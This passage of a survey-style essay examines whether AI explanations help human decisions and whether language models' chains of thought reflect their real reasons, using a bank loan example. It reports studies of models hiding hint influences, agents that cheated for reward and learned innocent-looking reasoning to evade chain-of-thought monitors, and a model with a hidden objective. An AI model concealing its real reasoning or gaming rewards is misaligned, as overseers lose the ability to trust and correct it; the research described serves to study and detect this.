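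Five studies with 731 people tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, which was the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance. On the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. At that size, following a line and looking for a wall takes much less effort than solving the maze. When the explanation gave the same route as a written list of directions ("left, left, up"), people had to trace it themselves, and they overrelied about as much as they did with no explanation.

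Two further results support the idea that people weighed effort against reward. When the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. In another study, raising the bonus for a correct answer from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance.

The maze results show that overreliance is not inevitable. But the mazes made explanations more helpful than they would be for much real advice, because a wrong answer always came with a visible mistake, such as a line through a wall. If the bank's system refuses an applicant who would have repaid, its reasons may contain no mistake that obvious.

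*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) generalizes the same idea, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. A good explanation lets someone quickly check an answer that may have taken much longer to find, as with the solution to a hard puzzle.

Explanations of the same type can differ in whether they let the reader check the system's answer. Suppose a system says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer at once. Now suppose it calls a film review positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the system, but the reader has to read the review to the end to learn that the reviewer was disappointed.

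Small changes to a task can matter just as much to whether an explanation helps. A highlighted route proves that a maze has a way out, but if the question is which of three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest routes to all three.

To support their account, Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier research. They judged that the explanation let people verify the answer in five of them, and in all five, people and the system together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores, without explanations. The difference is large, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable when the results were already available.

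Their account fits Jacovi and Goldberg's point that an unfaithful explanation can still improve decisions. For example, a highlighted route is useful even if the system found the exit some other way.

### Reasons written by language models

Most of these experiments used heatmaps, highlighted words or arguments written by people. Language models can now write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to measure how such arguments affect people's judgment.

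In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates because they could follow an explanation but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each participant saw eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants judged which answers were correct and earned a bonus for each good judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

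The table shows the results as percentages. The rates for wrong answers follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53 | 53.8 |
| The model's full chain of thought | 76.0 | 55 | 60.4 |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 64.6 | 52 | 56.2 |
| A later argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58 | 58.3 |
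| Later arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures are more favourable to the explanations than that conclusion suggests. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about two. Showing people arguments for and against an answer led to the least overreliance, but overall accuracy was the same as with the chain of thought. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily account for differences of a few points.

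*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gives clearer evidence that explanations can persuade people. Participants who saw only the predictions relied more on the accurate ones, so they could already tell good predictions from bad to some extent. Adding explanations from a language model made people rely on the predictions more, by at least as much when the predictions were inaccurate as when they were accurate. The explanations made no meaningful difference to average accuracy. The paper notes that this agrees with an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing to a bare prediction.

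The strongest contrary result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which tested people on LSAT questions. People who saw only a prediction answered 48.5% of the questions correctly, and people who also saw a language model's rationale answered 72.5% correctly. Rationales improved accuracy both when the prediction was correct (89.2% against 62.5%) and when it was incorrect (47.5% against 27.5%), so they did more than persuade people to agree with the prediction. Explanations written by experts helped much less, with an overall accuracy of 55.5%.

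An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check a rationale against the text. This seems to support Fok and Weld's account, but they had classed the written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment as not allowing verification. They could reply that a fuller argument gives the reader more to check. But their account is much less useful if nobody can predict which explanations people will be able to verify.

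Step-by-step reasoning also helped specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. Some had no help, and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three forms. Radiologists who saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

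Part of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only an answer. A regression that controlled for whether the advice was correct still showed a benefit from step-by-step reasoning. But the researchers found no significant benefit when they kept only the cases in which all the versions were right or all were wrong. That test also removed cases where the AI's help could have mattered most, so the cause of the gain remains uncertain.

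The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with wrong step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time when it came with no explanation, so the reasoning neither increased nor reduced overreliance. A third version listed five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, much as doctors do themselves. Radiologists who saw this list followed a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time. Offering alternatives doesn't necessarily make people more critical, although arguments against the answer may have done so in Palod's experiment.

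Readers may also miss mistakes in the reasoning itself. The 2025 paper *Critical or Compliant?* planted errors in chains of thought and asked people to find them. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who reported more trust found fewer errors. Participants were poor at noticing missing steps, perhaps because readers fill such gaps without realising it. Readers are therefore likely to scrutinise a fluent rationale least when it supports an answer they already favour.

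### What a loan officer can check

In 2020, adding explanations to a confidence score didn't seem to help people judge a system's advice. That has changed with fluent reasons, which can improve decisions when the reader has both the material and the knowledge to test them. They are most dangerous when a wrong answer comes with a plausible argument that the reader can't or doesn't test.

A loan officer may be able to check a system's reasons but not its prediction. If the system recommends refusing a loan mainly because of a $4,000 balance, she can open the account and see within a minute whether that figure is six months out of date. If it is, the recommendation may rest on a mistake. However persuasive the explanation, she can't check the prediction that the applicant will default, because two people can submit identical applications and one may repay while the other doesn't.

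Fok and Weld use a similar pair of loans to argue that researchers shouldn't judge reliance by how each case turns out. They say a person relies on a system appropriately if she follows it when it is more likely than she is to be right. So for the unpredictable part of lending, the officer may get more help from knowing how often the system has been right about similar applicants than from an argument about the current one.

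Even a reason the bank officer can check is useful only if she checks it, and the bank can partly control whether she does. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with measures that forced people to think before accepting advice, such as making them wait for the explanation. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and they did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how people use advice from language models, making verification more worthwhile can also reduce overreliance. An officer with three minutes for each application and a target for the number she closes has a strong incentive to accept the recommendation without checking it.

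## Are the reasons a language model gives the reasons it acted on?

A loan officer can check whether a savings balance of $4,000 is six months out of date, but not whether that balance is why the bank's language model recommended refusal. The model may have based its recommendation on the applicant's postcode and still written a sensible paragraph about savings.

Researchers can look for this kind of mismatch because they can give a model the same question twice and control what differs.

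### The hint test

A researcher asks a model a question and records the answer. She then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, she infers that the hint caused the switch and checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model finds the third side with Pythagoras' theorem, √(5² + 12²) = 13, and adds the three sides to get 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. A researcher then inserts a false line in the prompt that gives the sum of 5, 12 and 13 as 32. The model may repeat every step, write 32 in the last one and never mention the inserted line.

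The model had copied a number from its prompt, but an engineer who believed this reasoning would conclude that it was bad at addition and try to fix the wrong problem.

Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a chain of thought that mentions the hint may still contain steps that had no effect or leave out other causes that nobody tested, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Four requirements and three failures

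Barez and colleagues don't expect a chain of thought to describe everything that happens inside a model. They ask for a simplified account that names the important causes and correctly describes how those causes led to the answer. They set four requirements for it:

- Causal relevance means that each step matters. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step was irrelevant.
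- Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the stated reasoning and not from something the reasoning covers up.
- Completeness means that the account leaves out no important cause.
- Soundness means that the steps meet the proper standards for the subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits badly with the other three requirements. A model can reason wrongly, and an investigator wants an accurate report of that wrong reasoning. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, but they then call all four requirements jointly necessary.

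They match the requirements to failures that other researchers had found. In one experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for the new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern. The answers did not depend on the stated arguments, the steps in those arguments were irrelevant to the answers, and the arguments left out the real cause.

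Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) documented mistakes that models corrected without saying so. In the triangle problem, a model might calculate the third side as 16, then use 13 instead when adding the sides and give the correct perimeter. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a perimeter of 33, which is wrong. The step that produced 16 is unsound and has no bearing on the answer, and the explanation omits whatever produced 13. A careful reader can at least catch this failure, because both numbers are written down.

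A reader could not have detected the third failure from the text alone. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Part of the model worked like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while other parts did a calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. That method does give 95, but it is an incomplete description of what the model did. People also misreport their own methods. The model gave this explanation after the answer, so it was a rationale and not a chain of thought.

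Barez and colleagues consider the first of these accounts actively misleading because it describes a decision process the model did not use. The accounts that leave out a correction or a shortcut can still be of some use to a reader who checks them.

Such failures occur partly because a model computes many things at once, while a text can only describe them one at a time. A model asked for the square root of 144 may recall the fact, calculate it and match it to similar problems simultaneously. This makes it hard to test whether a written step contributed to the answer. If a researcher deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12" from the model's reasoning and it still answers 12, the line may have been irrelevant, or the model may have used it originally and reached 12 another way once it was gone. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because the edited reasoning may be a text that the model would never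 have written and handles poorly.

Many researchers rely on chains of thought despite these problems. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on the subject, and it labeled 217 as using methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful. Among papers on medical AI, it labeled 14 of 35 this way.

### How often models mention the hint

The best-known measurements come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so about 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer ones.

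In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, and the same six categories of hint. One hint was that a Stanford professor believed the answer was D. Another was that the model itself had chosen D in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the suggested wrong answer in 10,276 cases, excluding cases where the hint only reordered the options.

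Claude Sonnet 4 judged that 69.7% of the chains of thought presented the hint as something the answer relied on. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was almost unrelated to model size.

Young's second method counted any chain of thought containing certain keywords, such as a mention of the professor, and passed the rest to a panel of three language models. The overall rate by this method was 82.6%. The table gives both rates for each hint, in percent.

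| What the hint told the model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then a panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The difference is most informative for the expert's opinion. Nearly every chain of thought seems to have mentioned the professor, but only about half presented the professor's view as a reason for the answer. A bank's model could similarly list an applicant's postcode among her details, then attribute the refusal to her savings. An auditor who searched the text for "postcode" would find it and might be satisfied.

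Models' explanations mentioned the stolen answer key more often than they mentioned deferring to an expert. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag unethical behaviour, whereas admitting deference may conflict with training to reason independently. If he is right, how often a model's explanations mention an influence depends on what its developer trained it to flag.

The rates are hard to compare across studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time in Chen's experiment, 59% in Chua and Evans's and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the gap between his figure and Chen's to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A single percentage for a model's faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints the study used and what it counted as acknowledgement. Comparisons within one study are safer.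 Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's special training in reasoning, mentioned hints only 7% of the time, compared with R1's 59%.

Which text an investigator has also matters. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought in Young's study mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, which leaves little room for reasons in the reply. Either way, a bank that kept only the final answers would lose most of the evidence.

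### Answers settled before the reasoning

The hint test can't show when a model arrived at its answer. To learn that, researchers have to look at the model's internal activity, which they can record as a long list of numbers for each word it processes.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, recorded this activity at the last moment before a model began to reason. They tested five small models on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They averaged the activity over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

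w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here each μ is an average, and w is a direction in the space of activity. If the answer to a new question is already set to be "yes", the model's activity should point more in the direction of w. The researchers measured how well this predicts answers by the chance that activity before a "yes" scores higher along w than activity before a "no", where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

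Every model scored at least 0.98 on questions about historical anachronisms and acceptable social behaviour. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction problems, where the answer was harder to predict.

Logical deduction was also the task on which reasoning helped the models most. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, solved 65.4% of those problems when it had to answer at once and 89.6% when it could reason first. On social behaviour, it scored 89.8% without reasoning and 88.6% with it. The models seem to have had an answer before they started reasoning on questions they could already handle, and to have worked out more of the answer in writing on questions they couldn't.

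Cox and colleagues then tried to change the answers by pushing the activity along w while the model was writing. This flipped answers more often than a push of equal size in a random direction did. In one example, the model had correctly judged a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. After the push, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, it gave true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

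The invented fact about Messi shows that a model can produce reasoning to fit an answer. The experiment gives less clear evidence of how often this happens without a push. The researchers kept pushing until the model had given its answer, so they may have partly biased its final word. They tried one model trained specifically to reason and had little success changing its answers.

"Settled" may also be too strong a word, because a model can have an answer before it writes any reasoning and still change it when the reasoning points to a different one. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with dots, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when they substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, every model changed more than half its answers about anachronisms, the task where reasoning helped accuracy least.

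In September 2026, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested whether the reasoning involves the same internal concepts as the answer. They had five models of up to nine billion parameters answer each question directly, and again after a chain of thought. With a sparse autoencoder, the tool that breaks internal activity into features, they identified the concepts active at the moment of answering in both runs. They removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

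Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared concepts)

Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of other concepts had almost no effect. However, the amount of overlap was a poor guide to how much the shared concepts mattered. High overlap raised the chance of a large effect only from about 50% to 54%. In a case study of a question about Chinese folk art, some of the concepts that mattered never appeared in the written reasoning.

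A large Δp is doubtful evidence that a chain of thought is faithful, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. They used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so a large Δp is just as compatible with a model that already had its answer and used the same concepts to defend it. The measure also does not reflect what the sentences mean. The missing concepts in the case study are better evidence about the text, but they come from a few worked examples.

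### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint suggests option D, so the model examines D more closely, finds a real argument for it and chooses it for that reason. If the chain of thought gives the argument but omits the hint, the test would count it as unfaithful, even though the argument helped cause the answer.

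Young's version of the test can also err because it treats a hint as the cause whenever the answer changes to the suggested option. A model may occasionally make that change for unrelated reasons, and it would then have no influence from the hint to report in its chain of thought.

Barez and colleagues mention the objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The degree of danger depends on what the reader needs to know. If an engineer wants to know which argument for D influenced the model, the omission may matter little. But if a rejected applicant asks whether her postcode counted against her, an explanation that covers everything except the postcode doesn't answer her question.

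A stronger defence of chains of thought is that models sometimes need them. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that when a task is too hard for a model to solve at once, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text is part of the computation. Harmful behaviour that takes several steps of planning should then leave traces in the text. The logical deduction results fit this argument, since the answer was hardest to read in advance where the model relied most on its reasoning.

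Hint tests may provide little evidence about such tasks, because a model doesn't need to work anything out to choose D after a professor has recommended it. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend measuring faithfulness task by task.

Even so, a model that benefits from writing doesn't necessarily use the meaning of what it writes. Barez and colleagues describe work by Pfau and colleagues in which, after producing strings of meaningless dots, models solved problems they had previously failed. The dots gave them room for more computation. Even when the text is part of the computation, it can leave out other influences on the answer. The bank's model might have to work out the applicant's monthly repayments in writing and still be influenced by her postcode when it judges whether she can afford them.

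The defence also depends on how developers train their models. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that chains of thought could reveal when an AI agent was cheating on its tasks during training. When the researchers rewarded the model for reasoning that looked innocent, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. A developer who penalises a model for what its reasoning reveals can therefore make that reasoning less informative to anyone who later reads it as evidence.

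### Training models to admit an influence

If training can make a model's reasoning less honest, it might also make it more honest. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) aim to reward a model for reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's behaviour.

In their method, the model answers a question with and without a hint. A separate language model, the simulator, reads the question with the hint, along with the model's reasoning and answer, and predicts what the model would say without the hint. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the model rewrites its reasoning to state openly that the hint influenced it, with up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator can predict correctly. The researchers then train the model towards the faithful versions and away from the unfaithful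 ones.

The reward uses much the same test that Hong and Roth used to compare explanations. It doesn't discourage the model from following the hint, so a trained model may defer to professors as often as before, but its reasoning should show when it does.

In an example from Hase and Potts, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B noted this opinion, called the offence minor and answered no. After training, it wrote that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would have answered yes, but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view. It still answered no. The model mentioned the user's opinion both times, but it disclosed that the opinion had decided its answer only after training.

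On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the cases in which a hint changed the answer before training. After training, it detected 87%, with fewer than 3% false alarms. The model also became more likely to acknowledge kinds of hint that the researchers had kept out of training. Its accuracy usually fell by no more than one or two points. Telling a model to be faithful, or letting it reason for longer, helped much less.

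Other kinds of influence proved harder. Some hints gave evidence against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. To score models on these, Hase and Potts combined the share of influences detected with the share of false alarms:

score = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate))

In one experiment, the score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one.

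The researchers also replaced the hints with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training improved the simulator's predictions by only about two points, and on two of the four sets of questions that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Openness about hints did not carry over to these variations, so the researchers had to train for them separately.

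A bank could presumably use this method to make its model report when a postcode had affected a recommendation, but the bank would first have to think of postcodes as a possible influence. As with the hospital tags in X-rays, the method works best on influences that somebody already suspects.

### Reading the model's internal states

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found that a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

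The explanation was that the model had gone from Dallas to Texas, then to Austin. It predicted what would happen if somebody replaced Texas with another state, and the prediction could have failed. But the work took a lot of human effort for a single prompt. To find the features, the researchers also had to train a second model that imitates the original and is easier to read, so the explanation partly describes that second model rather than the original.

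Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a tool that needs fewer resources, the natural language autoencoder. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study. One copy receives a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a list of numbers h, and describes it in English. The other receives only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that reduce the squared distance between the two, ‖h − ĥ‖². On three Claude models, the estimates captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

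The tool helped engineers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes behaved as if an English-speaking user were Russian. The tool's descriptions reflected this even though nothing in the prompt suggested the user was Russian, so the engineers looked for the cause in the training data. They found translated prompts paired with responses left in the original language. The tool also helped an AI auditor with no access to the training data find the hidden objective in the model built by Marks and colleagues.

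Šekrst and Geld (October 2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training checks the wrong thing, because a description can be good enough to recover a state without being true of it. They imagine a description in which one half lists the apologetic vocabulary that sets the state off, such as "sorry", and the other half claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second copy may need only the vocabulary to recover the state. If the other half instead claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as much as the new wording changed the recovered numbers.

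Chains of thought have the same problem. Training rewards a chain of thought when it leads to a good answer, and a description when the right numbers can be recovered from it. Either can earn the reward while giving a false account of what the model was doing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims about the input text from the descriptions and measured how much worse the recovery became. Deleting true claims did the most damage, followed by false but related claims, then unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rewards closeness to the subject, and favors true claims only because they tend to be close. That still gives true claims a weak advantage, but the rate of invented details did not fall during training. The test also didn't cover claims about what the model was thinking or trying to do, which is what people most want the tool to reveal.

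Researchers can sometimes test a description of a model's internal activity by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes. When Claude was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", converted both versions back into numbers and shifted the model's activity by the difference. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Its internal state therefore influenced its choice of word.

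Šekrst and Geld accept such results but warn against overinterpreting them. Descriptions sometimes include the claim that a model believes somebody is testing it, and this claim becomes more common when researchers make the situation look more like a test. A state that merely registered artificial wording would respond in the same way, so calling it a belief goes beyond the evidence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means. This worked for the Russian replies because the engineers could find the bad examples in the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice fails where people need the tool most, because nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden goals to compare with the description.

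An investigator at the bank would face the same difficulty. If a description suggests that the model took the applicant's postcode into account, she can change the postcode and run the application several times to see whether the recommendation changes. She has no equally direct test for a description suggesting that the model was trying to deceive the bank.

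## People misreport their reasons too: should machines meet a higher standard?

Psychologists have found that people can be wrong about why they made a choice, even moments after making it. If the bank replaced its language model with a loan officer, she might refuse the applicant and say that the savings were too small. Most people would accept this as her reason, but she could be wrong about it.

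### False reasons for ordinary choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly.

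In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered quick questions. Students who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the words, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

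Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Maier that resembles the hint test for language models. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned Maier's hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint that Maier had found to be useless, and all of those people credited the useless hint.

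Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people are asked why they made a choice, they apply a general theory about what usually causes such choices rather than consult a memory of what happened in their minds. People who only read about the experiments guessed much the same causes as the participants reported, which suggests that the participants had no better source. Claude 3.5 Haiku did something similar when it described the addition method taught in school instead of the one it had used.

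The evidence has limits, some of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. Participants may have been right that something else mattered more, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are mistaken about what introspection should be able to reveal. The experiment also can't show which participants chose because of position, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway.

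In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

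Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). Including swaps that people reported noticing in an interview afterwards, the figure was no more than 26%. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that the interviews ruled out people simply having been afraid to mention the swap.

Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found people's reasons equally confident, detailed and emotional whether or not there had been a swap. Some reasons could not have been true, such as having chosen a blonde woman for her dark hair. Others fitted the original photograph, so people sometimes still gave their real reasons after a swap.

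Little depended on these choices, and a loan officer might pay more attention to her own. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose. Still, the experiment shows that people can give a confident, detailed reason without realizing it is false.

### The case for an equal standard

Courts and employers still rely on the reasons people give. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of a hiring committee. The committee explains its choice by describing what its members believed about the candidates and how those beliefs fitted their aim of finding the right one, and nobody asks what was happening in the members' brains.

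Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many proposals demand fuller explanations from AI than people give. They cite a UK House of Lords committee, which in 2018 opposed using any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Human judges don't meet that standard. A judge who has settled on a fair outcome may search afterwards for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, although that view may rest on little more than an impression.

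To describe what people should ask of machines, Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by the design of the system, and by beliefs and goals. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, her beliefs and goals explain her decision well enough. Describing her neurons would only obscure the explanation. For an automated decision, they suggest that a comparable explanation would state which factors counted and how much, or what would have had to change for the outcome to differ. They allow that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

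Doshi-Velez and Kortz also argue that the law should hold AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people, at least "for the present". A lower standard would give AI a "free pass" and let people who must normally explain their decisions avoid doing so by using a machine. A much higher one could hamper innovation, burden smaller companies and push developers towards systems that are easy to explain but perform worse.

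They also point out that people don't have to explain everything. They say society generally expects an explanation when a decision affects someone else, knowing about a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect one. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, but a jury need not explain why it believed a witness. Similarly, a smart toaster shouldn't need to provide reasons for when it stops toasting, but it might be reasonable to require a loan system to be slightly less accurate so that people can check it for discrimination.

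In 2017, before today's chatbots, Doshi-Velez and Kortz expected people to be better than machines at explaining a decision afterwards. They expected machines to be free of the biases that make human explanations unreliable, because a machine can store exactly what it received and did. A language model can now answer questions about its decision as readily as a loan officer can, but its answers may be no more accurate than the officer's. The advantage Doshi-Velez and Kortz saw in machines comes from the stored record, so it doesn't extend to what the model writes about itself.

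### Replies to the parity argument

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Someone can accept the first claim and still reject the second, because discovering that people are opaque may be a reason to demand more transparency from people as well, or from whichever of the two can more easily provide it.

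Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a higher standard for machines. They argue that important decisions should be as transparent as feasible at a reasonable cost. Engineers can often inspect an algorithm's design more easily than anyone can inspect a brain, and they can also change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm decides than for what another person decides. They accept that other considerations can override the higher standard, such as when a powerful but opaque system is needed because it could lead to a breakthrough.

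Their main example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor. When that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An explanation in terms of beliefs would be that the system wrongly "believed" the aircraft was pointing too high and acted accordingly. This leaves out the design fault that let one bad sensor cause a disaster.

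The example shows that an investigator needs to know about the design, but not that a refused loan applicant does. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with justifying decisions to people like the applicant, so the two sides are partly discussing explanations for different readers.

Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some systems have no reasons a person could state. They imagine an image classifier that detects dogs partly by calculating

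x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this number, and an approximation in everyday words might be unfaithful. A language model presents a different difficulty, since it can always produce a reason in everyday words, true or not.

Another argument for a higher standard is that one model can decide for millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also reach millions, such as those of a national supreme court, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. But under that rule, the bank's model should meet a higher standard than any one of its loan officers if the model handles every application. Different officers also have different prejudices, so an applicant refused by one might succeed with another. A model can repeat the same mistake for everybody, although this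 also makes the mistake easier to find in the bank's statistics.

Sanctions raise a harder problem, since nobody can fine or imprison a machine. Zerilli and colleagues consider this irrelevant to transparency, because sanctions exist to counteract bad motives and a machine without such motives doesn't need them. This argument has become less convincing, since the AI agents that Baker and colleagues studied cheated on their tasks to earn rewards.

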